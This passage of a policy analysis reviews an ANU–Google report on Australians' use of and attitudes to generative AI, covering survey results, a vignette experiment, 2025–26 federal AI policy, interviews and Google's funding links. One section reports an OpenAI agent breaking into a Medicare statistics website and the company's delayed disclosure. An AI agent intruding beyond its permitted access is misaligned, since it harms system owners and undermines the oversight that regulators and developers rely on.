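| No regulations are needed | 11.1% | 71.8% |

Respondents felt most strongly about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. Almost half (49.7%) strongly agreed with penalties for them.

Some of the 60.8% who supported a ban may not have wanted to forbid every use of AI. The statement did not distinguish between a fake video of an opponent and a volunteer using ChatGPT to translate a leaflet. At least 36% of respondents agreed with both a ban and a requirement that parties report their use of AI, although parties would have nothing to report under a complete ban. Some probably saw reporting as a second-best option, while others may have agreed with anything that sounded strict.

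The three statements about penalties for false information did not mention AI, so support for the penalties is better evidence that Australians want truthful campaigns than that they want special rules for AI.

Only 22.1% thought AI in campaigns was well regulated, but 34.6% neither agreed nor disagreed, and many people probably did not know what the rules were. People under 35 were more satisfied with the rules than those aged 55 and over (29.1% compared with 15.4%). People who spoke a language other than English at home were also more satisfied than those who spoke only English (30.7% compared with 20.4%).

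### The vignette experiment

Most of these questions were about generative AI in general. Herrington and colleagues ran a vignette experiment to find out what makes a particular use acceptable. Respondents read a short invented scenario whose details varied at random.

Respondents imagined reading a document that a named professional had created with some help from AI. One might have read about a female doctor in her 50s or 60s whom they had known for many years and who had used AI to generate about half of the document. Another might have read about a male journalist in his 20s whom they had never met and who had used AI for a small proportion of the text.

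| Detail | Versions |
|---|---|
| Name | 20 female and 20 male names; a quarter suggested an Anglo-Celtic background and the rest a minority background |
| Profession | Journalist, academic researcher, government official, medical doctor or lawyer |
| Age | 20s, 30s or 40s, 50s or 60s |
| Familiarity | Known for many years, or never met |
| Share of the document generated by AI | A small proportion, some, about half or most |

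The names came from a 2012 study by Booth, Leigh and Varganova of discrimination in the Australian labour market. For each of the other details, every version was equally likely to appear.

Because scenarios were assigned at random, people who read about a stranger were similar, on average, to those who read about an old acquaintance, and their scenarios had the same mix of professions, ages and AI shares. If the two groups' answers differed by more than chance would explain, familiarity must have been the reason. Not counting the names, there were 120 possible combinations of details, with about 30 respondents for each, so the experiment could measure the average effect of each detail but not the effect of a particular combination.

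#### Overall answers

After reading the scenario, respondents judged four statements.

| Statement | Agreed | Neither | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is an acceptable use of generative AI | 29.3% | 35.6% | 35.1% |
| The document should carry a label | 77.3% | 16.0% | 6.8% |
| This person is not doing their job properly | 41.5% | 39.3% | 19.3% |
| The government should regulate this type of use | 61.4% | 26.9% | 11.7% |

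Wanting a label did not necessarily mean disapproval. At least 42% of respondents wanted one without saying that the use was unacceptable.

These overall figures depend on the scenarios the researchers chose. In half of them, AI had generated about half or most of the document. If AI had generated only a small proportion of the document in every scenario, more than 29.3% would have found the use acceptable. The scenarios also left out facts that would matter to many readers, such as what kind of document it was and whether the professional had checked the AI's work. The figures are therefore not a general measure of how many Australians accept AI at work.

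#### What changed the answers

The effects of the scenario's details are more informative, because they do not depend so heavily on that mix.

| Detail | Acceptable use | Should carry a label | Not doing the job properly | Government should regulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender or ethnicity suggested by the name | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Professional's age | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
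| Official or doctor instead of a journalist | No effect | No effect | Less agreement | More agreement |
| Smaller AI share | More agreement | Conflicting accounts | Less agreement | No effect |
| Stranger instead of an acquaintance | Less agreement | Slightly more agreement | More agreement | No effect |

Respondents judged strangers more harshly than people they had supposedly known for years, even when the AI had done the same amount of work. They may have assumed that someone they knew would check the text or had a good reason for using AI.

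Respondents were less likely to fault officials and doctors than journalists for using AI, but more likely to want the government to regulate officials' and doctors' use of it. This may be because writing is the core of a journalist's job, while doctors and officials write documents to support other work. Mistakes in those documents can also affect someone's treatment or benefits. The amount of AI text changed respondents' opinions of the person but not their support for regulation, which fits the idea that they wanted rules where more was at stake.

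Herrington and colleagues contradict themselves about labelling. In their detailed results, they write that people were more likely to want a label when AI had generated a smaller share of the document, but in their summary of the experiment, one page later, they write that smaller shares reduced support for labelling.

The summary is probably right. Respondents who read about a stranger found the use less acceptable and were more likely to want a label, so a larger AI share would probably have the same two effects. The statement also described a label marking the document as "produced by Generative AI", which would be misleading if AI had written only a few lines. The other version is still possible, because readers might think a label more necessary when they would be unlikely to notice the AI text themselves. The full results, which would settle the matter, and the sizes of the effects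 are in the unpublished appendix.

Herrington and colleagues call the association with familiarity "large" but give no percentage for either group, so acceptance could have been five or 20 percentage points higher among people who knew the professional.

"No effect" in the table means the researchers found no statistically significant difference, though a small one could still exist. About 1,790 people read about a woman and about as many read about a man. With groups of that size, chance alone could shift the difference in acceptability by about three percentage points either way. For two professions with about 715 readers each, the shift could be almost five points. The researchers would probably have missed a bias of one or two points against a group. Some respondents may also have overlooked a name that appeared once in a made-up scenario.

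False positives are a smaller risk. If the researchers compared each version of a detail with a base case, as they did with journalists, they made about a dozen comparisons for each statement, or 48 in all. At the 5% significance level they used, chance would produce two or three significant results even if no detail in the scenario affected the answers. Familiarity influenced three of the four answers in a consistent direction, so that result is unlikely to be due to chance.

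#### Differences between respondents

Women and older people were less likely to find their scenario acceptable and more likely to want a label and government regulation. Graduates were less likely to want regulation. Place of residence, country of birth, language and employment made no significant difference.

Herrington and colleagues are "reasonably confident" about cause and effect here too, because opinions about a scenario cannot change a person's age or sex. Other explanations are still possible. For example, older respondents' caution could be due to their having much less experience of generative AI, rather than to age itself.

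Young people and graduates trusted the government most, but they were less keen for it to regulate the use of AI in the scenarios. Older people wanted more regulation even though they trusted the government less. They may have distrusted unregulated AI even more than the government.

### The Safe AI Campaign's poll

Three months after the ANU survey, Talbot Mills Research asked a stricter question about responsibility in an online survey of 2,010 adults, conducted between 20 and 28 January. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) presents the results. The campaign is an advocacy group that argues for clear and enforceable rules on AI, and the philanthropic Minderoo Foundation hosts the report on its website.

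Respondents could name only one group as most responsible for managing the risks of AI. The government came first with 38%, followed by technology companies and AI providers (27%), the public and users (12%) and international bodies (9%). Another 12% were unsure.

The government came first in both surveys, despite the different questions. In the ANU survey, more people gave responsibility to users than to developers or providers, but in the campaign's poll, technology companies led users by more than two to one. The wording can explain this difference. Most people will agree that users should govern "their own use", but few think users should take the lead in managing the risks of AI as a whole.

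The government's share had fallen from 42% in the campaign's previous poll, in August 2025. Over the same period, support for regulation became stronger.

| Preferred approach | August 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules that limit risk, even if they slow innovation | 28% | 36% |
| A balanced approach that protects people but allows innovation | 61% | 53% |
| Minimal rules, with regulation only if problems arise | 7% | 5% |

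If both polls had about 2,000 respondents, the eight-point rise in support for strict rules is much larger than chance would normally produce. The "balanced" option was still the most popular, but it offered both safety and innovation, so it was an easy choice for anyone without a firm opinion. When the pollsters made the people who chose it pick one of the other two options, total support rose to 69% for strict rules, compared with 22% for minimal rules. The campaign emphasises the 69%, but that figure includes many people who first chose the balanced option.

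In another question, 62% of respondents said technology companies were more likely to be "pursuing profits at any cost", while 28% said they were more likely to be putting appropriate safeguards in place. These views are harsher than those in the ANU survey, where 43.3% trusted the companies at least somewhat. The campaign's question offered only a flattering description and a very unflattering one, with no option for a company that does some of both.

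The poll supports the ANU finding on misinformation, with 84% of respondents very or moderately concerned about false or misleading content from AI. In the past six months, 59% had seen an image or video and been unsure whether it was real or AI-generated. This figure doesn't measure how many people were deceived, because someone who believes a fake would not report being unsure about it.

Many workplaces lacked the AI rules that most people wanted. In the ANU survey, 61.0% of adults said organisations should govern their use of generative AI. In the campaign's poll, 34% of people with jobs said their workplace had guidelines on AI, and 54% said it did not. Among people who used AI at work, 48% had guidelines. The share was 45% among professionals and 14% among machinery operators and labourers.

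Only 4% of respondents recalled seeing or hearing anything about new government plans for AI, and 9% recognised the AI Safety Institute or the National AI Plan when the questionnaire named them. After reading a sentence about each, 57% expected the institute to be effective and 54% expected the plan to be. Those sentences described what the government intended, so the answers show how people liked the aims rather than what they thought of the results.

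### AI policy since October 2025

The federal government had considered stricter rules before the ANU survey. In September 2024, it published a voluntary safety standard and sought comments on mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings (Australian Government, 2024). By 2025 it preferred light regulation that would help productivity, according to the law firm Lander & Rogers.

Ministers announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2025, weeks after the survey closed, in the Australian Government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*. Its job is to evaluate what new AI systems can do, share information and support action on possible risks. *From Principles to Power Points*, by the law firm Clayton Utz, notes that the National AI Plan followed in December.

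The plan relied mainly on existing law. Its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes reviews of how current rules apply to AI in areas such as healthcare and medical devices, and mentions possible restrictions on "nudify" apps, which create fake nude images of people. The government was firmer on copyright and ruled out an exception that would have let developers mine creative works for text and data.

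#### The Office of AI and the national standards

In early July 2026, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for technology, rejected the idea of putting one agency in charge of AI safety. He said the government would pursue AI safety "through every relevant agency and regulator", according to *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), a page on the website of Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament.

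On 15 July, six days after ANU publicised its findings, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a set of Australian Standards for AI. The announcement, *AI in Australia's interests*, focuses on large data centres, which would have to pay for their own new power supply and use water efficiently. It also promises that no company should train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control. It does not mention the ANU survey.

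The government set up an Office of AI on the same day. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*, its task is to coordinate agencies as they design the standards and turn them into law. It is a policy office within the prime minister's department rather than the independent authority that 48.1% of the survey's respondents supported.

A week later, ministers listed their plans for protecting the public in the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*:

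- a "digital duty of care", which would make AI companies build in safety and act on potential harms before they occur
- further reform of privacy law
- work with unions and employers on AI safety in the workplace
- possible changes to consumer law to deal with AI agents that shop for people and with prices based on surveillance of customers
- a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies

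The Australian Government also reported that the AI Safety Institute had begun testing the most advanced AI systems. Fraser (2026), a legal academic, welcomed the "renewed energy" in AI policy.

National Cabinet, in which the prime minister meets the leaders of the states and territories, backed the standards in August. The law firm Clayton Utz wrote in *Nine governments, one rulebook* that it was unclear what the planned conditions on "delivering AI training" would involve. A September consultation paper gave more detail. It proposed rules for data centres of 30 megawatts or more and safety conditions for training the most advanced models, including a duty to report incidents, according to *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026). The government has also published draft bills on privacy and the digital duty of care.

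#### The Medicare breach and the planned regulator

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI later apologised for the breach and its slow response. Albanese said the direct consequences were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

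On 10 November, Albanese announced a dedicated regulator for "frontier" AI companies, which develop the most capable models. Under the planned law, these companies would have to:

- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- notify the government rapidly of incidents, including cases in which a model acts against its developer's intentions

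White adds in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that companies would have to keep disclosing information about their safety and security frameworks. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments. The regulator could impose penalties, but the government has not announced their size.

A government review of the breach made 18 recommendations, and Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the government accepted them all. One was to consider changes to criminal law. A possible new offence would apply if a company's model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government has withheld the full review, and Albanese suggested this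 was for national security reasons. The Australian Computer Society, which publishes Information Age, asked where the government would find people qualified to test the models.

The new regulator only partly reverses Charlton's July position. It would supervise a small number of frontier companies, while existing agencies would still handle everyday problems such as privacy breaches and unfair prices. As of early December 2026, the national standards were not yet law, but the government plans to legislate them in early 2027.

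These plans broadly match the respondents' support for government action, but they deal with different problems. Herrington and colleagues did not ask about data centres or AI agents that break into websites, and the planned regulator would have little to do with a lawyer who uses a chatbot to draft a letter.

#### Election rules and labelling

In the survey, 76.1% wanted election messages to name their source. Australian federal law requires many kinds of campaign material to carry an authorisation showing who is responsible for it, so some of these people may have been supporting a rule that already existed, or asking for one with fewer gaps.

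In September 2026 the Australian Electoral Commission (AEC) published a discussion paper, *Review of the Commonwealth Electoral (Authorisation of Voter Communication) Determination 2021* (2026), on how authorisations should appear in newer kinds of digital communication. One section covers the labelling of deepfakes. Submissions closed on 12 October, and the AEC hopes to recommend changes before the next federal election. The review covers only the form that authorisations take, and changing the underlying electoral law is up to Parliament.

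Jeff Pope of the AEC warned in October that AI was spreading misinformation and worsening threats against political figures. He also said he was not solely responsible for fixing the problem, according to The Queenslander's *‘Biting heads off puppies’* (2026).

The July and November plans do not include a general duty to label documents written with AI's help, although labelling had more support than regulation in the vignette experiment. The closest new requirement starts on 10 December 2026, when organisations covered by the Privacy Act must say in their privacy policies if a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. Neely notes that the rule applies even when a person reviews the program's output. A clinic might have to disclose in its privacy policy that software helps to decide on treatment, but it would not have to label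 a doctor's letter written with AI's help.

More than three-quarters of respondents supported penalties for false campaign claims, which exist in parts of Australia. South Australia has had a law against misleading political advertising for 40 years, and the Australian Capital Territory also has one, according to Bill Browne of the Australia Institute in The New Daily's *Voters want truth in political advertising. Will our politicians listen?* (2026). More than 31,500 people in New South Wales signed a petition for similar rules before the state election in March 2027. The state parliament debated it, but neither the Labor government nor the opposition committed to a law, according to The Point's *NSW heads towards election without laws against misleading political ads* (2026).

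## Interviews with fifteen senior people and the report's recommendations

Herrington and colleagues also interviewed 15 senior people about AI in their organisations. They most often cited productivity as the reason for adopting it and security and privacy as the reason for holding back. They thought Australia should adapt existing AI models instead of building its own from scratch. The report's six recommendations rely more on these interviews than on the survey.

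### The interviewees

The six women and nine men came from nine organisations. These included two federal departments (one responsible for infrastructure and communications, the other for employment), the consulting firm KPMG, the national science agency CSIRO, the National Film and Sound Archive and ANU. The others were technology companies, which Herrington and colleagues do not name.

The researchers recruited people through their own networks, looking for leaders in industries they regarded as early adopters of generative AI. These leaders had experience with it to describe, but they probably knew more about AI, and liked it more, than most Australian managers. KPMG also sells advice on AI. None of the named organisations is a small business, a farm or a hospital.

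Each interview lasted about an hour. The researchers transcribed the recordings, removed identifying details and used NVivo, a program for analysing text, to label passages by theme. They drew the themes from the transcripts instead of fixing a list in advance, then counted how often each one came up.

The percentages are shares of mentions, not of people or organisations, so someone who raised productivity five times could count for more than four people who each raised it once. Herrington and colleagues do not report the number of mentions or how many people raised each theme.

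Fifteen interviews are enough to find most of the common reasons for adopting or avoiding AI. If 20% of leaders had a particular concern, at least one of 15 randomly chosen leaders would have it 96% of the time. For a concern shared by 5%, the chance would be 54%. But 15 people are far too few to measure how common a view is. If eight of them held it, the true share could be from about 27% to 79%, even with random selection. The interviews also cannot show why some organisations adopt AI and others do not, because the researchers looked only for adopters.

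### Reasons for adopting AI and for holding back

| Reason for adopting AI | Share of mentions | Reason for holding back | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 27% | Security and privacy | 18% |
| Strategy | 23% | Authenticity | 15% |
| Value | 20% | Inaccuracy | 13% |
| Quality | 14% | Environmental and cultural impacts | 13% |
| Automation | 10% | "Endorsement" | 13% |
| Compliance | 3% | Disappointment with outputs | 10% |
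| Personal use | 3% | Need for human intervention | 8% |
| | | Compliance anxiety | 7% |
| | | Explainability | 3% |

"Authenticity" is the worry that a document no longer reflects its author's own thinking. One interviewee admitted accepting an argument from AI because it was neatly presented, and feared being unable to defend it. "Compliance anxiety" is the fear of breaking rules that are unclear or still changing. Herrington and colleagues do not explain "endorsement", which appears in their chart but not in their text.

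The differences between neighbouring themes are small. The smallest total that fits the percentages for holding back is 61 mentions. With that total, 11 would be about security and privacy and nine about authenticity, so a single interviewee could have changed their order.

The order also depends on how the researchers divided the themes. Inaccuracy, disappointment and the need for human intervention all concern output that is not good enough to use as it is. Together they account for 31% of mentions, well ahead of security and privacy.

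Poor output undermines the main reason for adopting AI, which is to save time, if correcting a draft takes as long as writing the document would have. One interviewee said, "I will spend another hour or two just correcting what it has created." Public servants in the government's Copilot trial had a similar experience.

Some of the report's conclusions go beyond the interview evidence. Herrington and colleagues write that people in industry and research used the widest range of AI tools, but that range was nine types, compared with eight in government and three in education, where few people were interviewed. In the executive summary, they call gaps in skills and leadership confidence major determinants of successful adoption, but neither is among the nine reasons for holding back. They also report a consensus for standardising access to AI tools across the public service, which the interview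 chapter does not discuss.

### "AI as Hero" and "AI as Villain"

Herrington and colleagues sorted the interviewees' broader remarks into two kinds of story. In "AI as Hero", AI saves the day or makes something newly possible. One person believed society was at the start of a "golden age", and another was excited that AI had made it much easier to build a software prototype. In "AI as Villain", AI causes harm. One interviewee thought AI gave bad actors at least as much leverage as good ones.

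The hero stories were more common, as one would expect among early adopters, and the same people often told both hero and villain stories. The person who praised AI for writing software was "blasé" about using it for long documents. In one of the two published villain quotations, about AI turning brains "to mush", the speaker was describing what they thought other people believed.

The researchers suggest that these stories help determine whether people adopt AI. They may, but people could equally base their stories on their experience of using it. Interviewing the same people before and after their organisations introduced AI would help distinguish between these explanations.

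### Adoption in other organisations

Larger studies show that most Australian organisations used AI much less than the interviewees did. Reserve Bank staff held guided interviews with 105 medium and large firms between June and August 2025 for *Technology Investment and AI* (2025). Two-thirds had adopted AI, but nearly 40% of all the firms made only minimal use of it, typically through assistants such as Copilot or ChatGPT. About 30% had gone further, for example by using AI to forecast demand or detect fraud. Few reported material gains in productivity.

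The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) surveyed nearly 7,000 businesses of all sizes between October 2025 and February 2026. Only 12% had used AI in the 2024–25 financial year, according to the ABS's *Business adoption of Artificial Intelligence accelerates in 2024–25*. Among large businesses, 35% had used it, up from 9% three years earlier, compared with about 11% of small and micro businesses. Use was highest in the information, media and telecommunications industry, at 38%.

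Other surveys of small and medium enterprises (SMEs) put the figure far higher. The Australian Government's monthly tracker found that 43% had adopted AI to some degree between December 2025 and February 2026. *NAB report reveals AI adoption highest for SMEs in property and finance* (Tse, 2026) gives a figure of 42%, based on a survey of about 670 SMEs by the bank NAB in November and December 2025.

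Growth since the financial year the ABS asked about is unlikely to explain much of this gap, since the tracker's figure was already 45% in the previous quarter. Differences in the samples and questions probably matter more. The tracker recruits through research panels, according to the National AI Centre's *How we collect data on AI adoption*, and business owners who join a panel may be more comfortable with technology than others. An owner whose staff use ChatGPT on their own initiative could also reasonably answer either yes or no when asked whether the business uses AI. The RBA found that employees, not employers, often led adoption. Their unofficial use also helps explain why Gillespie and colleagues found that 49% of employees regularly used AI at work, when only 12% of businesses reported using it.

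The tracker's small movements are weak evidence about the trend. Each monthly figure comes from about 400 businesses, so even if they were chosen at random, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. The rise to 44% in February, which the Australian Government describes as a rebound, could easily be due to chance.

Surveys that measure how deeply businesses have adopted AI give much lower figures. Treasury advised that about two-thirds of businesses used AI but fewer than 10% had adopted it significantly, according to Dynamic Business' *Why most small businesses using AI still aren’t seeing productivity gains*. A small-business council found that 14% of small businesses had meaningfully integrated it. But Page's (2026) *Australian AI readiness drops* reports that 89% of the Australian senior business leaders surveyed by the technology services company Kyndryl said they were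 using AI beyond pilot projects. A survey of only senior people like the ANU interviewees could produce a similarly high figure.

Among businesses in the tracker with no plans to adopt AI, 54% said it was not relevant to them, and another 19% did not know how to use it. The ANU interviewees did not cite irrelevance as a reason for holding back, probably because the researchers had chosen people who already saw a use for AI. Adoption was below 30% in construction and agriculture but above 50% in health and education.

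Employers have so far seen little effect on hiring. Xinhua's *Two-thirds of Australian businesses expect no AI impact on job vacancies* (2026) reports that 4% of businesses told the ABS in August 2026 that AI had reduced their job vacancies, while 82% reported no effect. Those figures do not cover the loss of existing jobs. About half of the firms the RBA surveyed expected AI to reduce their staff slightly over three years, if nothing else changed.

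### The argument over an Australian model

The interviewees strongly agreed that Australia could develop its own AI capability without building a new model. They preferred to adapt existing models, for example by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a smaller body of specialised material. A government agency could fine-tune a model on Australian law for a small fraction of the cost of training one from scratch. Some interviewees also asked whose values an "Australian AI" would represent, and one said the country first had to work out its own identity.

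In June 2026, the month after the date on Herrington and colleagues' report, the US government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, over fears that users could get around their safeguards. It soon lifted the ban, but the episode exposed a weakness in the interviewees' approach. If a fine-tuned model runs on an American company's servers, the company or its government can cut off access. Australians could keep using a model they had downloaded and ran themselves, such as one of Meta's Llama models, which some interviewees already used.

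In *Why Australia shouldn't try to build its own AI*, Shen (2026) argues that the ban was no reason to build a frontier model. Training one is likely to cost more than US$1 billion by 2027. France, Japan, South Korea and several other countries have invested billions in domestic AI without matching the leading American or Chinese models. Shen wants Australia to focus on influencing how the US shares its models with allies, since national security work needs the best ones.

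The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* argues for a less advanced model under Australian control. France built models good enough to run a government and an economy without trying to match the frontier. With such a model in reserve, losing access to American ones would be an inconvenience instead of a disaster. This answers Shen's point about cost better than the one about performance, because a weaker model might miss a software flaw that an attacker's better model could find.

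Australian models already exist. In November 2026, Trellis Data launched one with 220 billion parameters, the internal values a model learns in training. The company said the model ranked 43rd in the world, but Telecompaper's *Trellis Data launches 220-billion-parameter sovereign AI model in Australia* notes that the announcement did not identify the ranking or benchmark.

Some federal agencies want American companies to train and host their models in Australia. According to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026), the head of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyberintelligence agency, told a parliamentary inquiry in September that its access to frontier models depended entirely on a digital connection with the US. A defence official warned that someone overseas could "have a bad day" and turn the technology off. Local hosting would protect against a broken connection,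 but the American companies would still have to obey American law.

In *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, the United States Studies Centre, a think tank, accepts that Australia will depend on American models. It recommends that Australia gain bargaining power by investing in things the US needs, such as critical minerals and computing infrastructure, but concedes that none of these yet provides enough leverage.

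The interviewees' preference for adaptation is sensible for everyday work, where cost and local knowledge matter most, but it does not address what defence and essential services should do if access ends.

### The six recommendations

Herrington and colleagues list six "key policy insights" and explain each in one sentence. They do not say which agency should act on the insights, what that would cost or how to measure success.

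| Recommendation | Support in the survey | Support in the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Invest in AI skills and digital inclusion | Strong: gaps in use by age, education and location, and 57.0% limited by a lack of training | Some: an interviewee valued mandatory training |
| Develop standards and education for trustworthy AI | Strong: majorities for labelling and government regulation | Strong: concerns about inaccuracy and unclear rules |
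| Help each sector adapt and fine-tune existing models | None | Strong: wide agreement among interviewees |
| Build cultural and ethical considerations into AI governance | None | Partial: questions about values and identity |
| Recognise human factors such as identity, stories and trust | Weak: measured trust in institutions, but not its effect on use | Partial: the hero and villain stories |
| Make Australia a leader in sustainable, values-based AI | None | Partial: concern about the environment and support for a distinctive approach |

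The recommendation on culture and ethics includes First Nations data sovereignty, the principle that Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people should govern data about themselves. Herrington and colleagues base this on earlier scholarship. They publish no survey results for First Nations people and quote no interviewees on the subject.

The last recommendation also assumes that Australia has "regulatory strengths" to build on, which neither the survey nor the interviews tested. Few survey respondents thought AI in election campaigns was well regulated.

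None of the report's six recommendations mentions privacy or elections. Yet two of its clearest findings were that privacy was the leading concern in both the survey and the interviews, and that most adults were concerned about generative AI in politics. The executive summary does call for action on privacy, just before it lists the recommendations.

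## The release in July 2026 and Google's part in it

ANU publicised the report almost nine months after the survey closed. The figures in its release were correct, but some of the wording overstated them, and news stories changed them further. Google was ANU's partner in the report, which does not state what the company paid or how much say it had in the research.

### From the survey to the release

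Access dates in the reference list suggest that Herrington and colleagues were already reading for the project in January 2025. They do not date the interviews, but one interviewee contrasted the government's plans for AI with those of "the previous Albanese government", so that interview probably took place after the May 2025 election.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 8–19 October 2025 | The Online Research Unit carries out the survey |
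| 27 November 2025 | Latest access date in the report's references |
| 27 February 2026 | ANU's online repository creates a record for the report |
| May 2026 | Date on the title page |
| June 2026 | Date in the file name of the cover |
| 9 July 2026 | ANU issues its news release |
| 22 July 2026 | Date in the file name of the updated PDF |

The abstract in Herrington and colleagues' repository record matches the first paragraph of the executive summary word for word, so they had probably written at least that paragraph more than four months before the release. The record does not show when the public could first download the report.

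The current PDF has "UPDATE" in its internal file name, but it contains no list of changes, and its title page still gives May 2026. Readers therefore can't tell whether it differs from the version journalists saw in early July. The update did not add the missing appendices or resolve the contradiction about labelling in the vignette experiment.

The delay matters because ANU did not give the survey date in its release and wrote in the present tense that use "is already common". Readers could easily have taken 48.6% as the figure for July 2026. In both of Australia's repeated surveys, use had risen by 11 percentage points in the latest year. At that rate, it would have risen by about eight more points between October and July.

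### What the release emphasised

ANU opened its release by stating that "most users" found that generative AI improved how they did their jobs or study. The release omits the report's figures, which were 51.9% of users with jobs and 59.9% of student users. "Most" is correct for both groups, though only barely for users with jobs. It would not be correct if workers who don't use generative AI were also counted, even among managers and professionals.

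The release also quotes Nicholas Biddle as saying that almost half of Australians (48.1%) believed an independent authority should govern generative AI. This was the least popular of the six options in the survey, although it was less than a percentage point behind technology developers and providers. ANU gave the figure for government but left out the higher ones for individual organisations and users, so a reader would naturally assume that the independent authority had come second.

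Biddle also said that 79.4% were "concerned or very concerned" about generative AI in politics. More than half of that group had chosen "somewhat concerned", a weaker answer than "concerned".

The release also describes what "senior leaders" thought of AI without mentioning that there were only 15 of them or that the researchers had found them through their own networks. Like the executive summary, it lists the extra work people did in the time they saved but omits personal time, the most common answer.

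These choices look more like ordinary publicity than a slant in Google's favour. "Most users" and the list of extra work make the technology look good, but in the quotations Biddle stresses regulation and political risk. The university's magazine, ANU Reporter, ran the same text under a more balanced headline, *Many Australians are using AI but attitudes towards the technology vary*.

### How news stories changed the findings

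WIN News, a television news service, made the largest error. It reported that almost half of the people surveyed admitted using generative AI "to undertake complex tasks, handle big chunks of work or for creative activities", according to the transcript in *How do Australians use AI?* by the ANU School of Cybernetics.

The three activities come from the question about what users did with the time they had saved. The share of all adults who spent saved time on more complex tasks was:

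0.486 × 0.722 × 0.593 = 0.208

That is about 21%, compared with 20% for more of the same work and 19% for creative tasks. Only 35% of adults had saved any time, so the share who did at least one of the three cannot have been close to half. Those who did may not have used AI for the extra tasks.

ANU's release had listed the same activities in nearly the same words, and WIN News evidently attached them to the headline figure. The ANU School of Cybernetics explains the 48.6% correctly in the text above the video but does not point out the video's mistake.

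AAP's story made a smaller change with a similar effect. In *Fears AI in politics could misinform, leak private data*, Banfield wrote that almost half of adults "use" the technology, but the survey had found that they had used it at least once. Probably between a quarter and a third of adults used it every week. Banfield also called usage "skyrocketing" and wrote that take-up was surging among young people. Respondents' recollections of when they started suggest rapid growth overall, but the published results show only that young people were more likely to have used generative AI, not that their use was growing faster than other people's.

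Banfield told readers about the partnership with Google. The WIN News transcript mentions the company only as the maker of Gemini.

### What the report discloses about Google

The cover and title page carry the subtitle "A Partnership between Google and ANU". Three of the four authors work at ANU's School of Cybernetics, and the fourth, Biddle, works at its School of Politics and International Relations. No Google employee is an author.

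The report has no statement of funding or competing interests. Herrington and colleagues do not say whether Google paid for the survey, suggested questions, read drafts or had to approve the text. "Partnership" could mean anything from a grant with no conditions to close involvement in the design. Neither their web page for the project nor the abstract in the repository mentions Google.

Google contributed no usage data to the published results, though its records of how people use its products could have provided a check on what respondents said about themselves. Nordqvist (2026), in *What Google's new AI study tells us*, describes a study of 15 million anonymised conversations with Google's AI tools, which the company published two weeks after ANU's release.

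Google does not appear to have commented publicly on the ANU findings. On 31 July, its head of government affairs in Australia promoted a Public First report on AI in a post that did not mention the ANU report.

### Google's other support for Australian research

The partnership was one of many that Google had formed in Australia. In 2021 Google announced a $1 billion Digital Future Initiative for Australian infrastructure, research and partnerships. CSIRO's *Google Australia announces 1 billion Digital Future Initiative* lists early projects with CSIRO on subjects such as natural hazards and the Great Barrier Reef, and with Macquarie University on quantum computing. CSIRO was also one of the nine organisations represented in ANU's interviews.

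*More's possible for Australia with AI* (Silva, 2025) also mentions Google's work with the University of Western Australia on speech recognition for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, and with the University of Newcastle on geothermal energy. In March, the University of Sydney (2026) announced that Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, would fund six of the university's projects. Some of the money supports the university's Centre for AI, Trust and Governance, which aims to inform government policy on AI.

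ANU also receives other funding from Google. The ANU School of Computing, which is in the same college as the School of Cybernetics, has announced Google funding for six streams of research and teaching, without giving the amount. The streams include a programming course that uses generative AI throughout and a study of how language models persuade people.

None of this shows that Google influenced the adoption report. The persuasion study could produce results that embarrass the company. But a university that hopes for further grants has a reason to stay on good terms with the donor, even if the donor never asks for anything.

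### What Google stands to gain

Google makes money from AI subscriptions and cloud services, and from advertising in products that increasingly contain AI. Lovett (2026), in *Building Australia's Future*, cites an estimate by Public First that Google's products enabled $59 billion of economic activity for Australian businesses in 2025. The same research suggests that adopting AI could be worth $240 billion to Australia and raise annual labour productivity growth to 1.6% over the decade to 2035, which is well above recent growth.

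Google has openly campaigned for wider use of AI. It calls for "widespread adoption" across government and society in its *Australia AI opportunity agenda*. In a statement in the Business Council of Australia's *AI agenda*, it argues that "we need to intentionally drive adoption", along with "sensible evidence based guardrails". Silva, who runs Google in Australia and New Zealand, wants more AI training and promotes the company's own AI Essentials course for this.

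Parts of the ANU report suit this campaign. More than half of respondents said that a lack of training or skills limited their use, and the report's first recommendation is to invest in AI skills and digital inclusion. Public First makes a similar argument in its research for Google, warning that an "adoption gap" could reduce AI's economic benefits to Australia by 27%.

Google has also tried to influence regulation. According to the technology news site InnovationAus, it recommended that the government consider a copyright exception for text and data mining, which involves copying large bodies of material for computer analysis. Such an exception could let developers train AI on creative works without permission. Mallesons' *Creators first?* (2025) explains that the government ruled out a broad version in October 2025, the month of the ANU survey. DIGI, an industry group whose members include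 Google, publicly argued that existing regulation was sufficient, according to *Australia's new AI rules protect data centres, not citizens*, an opinion article in Pearls and Irritations.

Herrington and colleagues report no questions about copyright, although it was one of the main disputes between AI developers and Australian artists at the time. They may have had no room for it in a survey about adoption.

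### Whether the partnership weakens the findings

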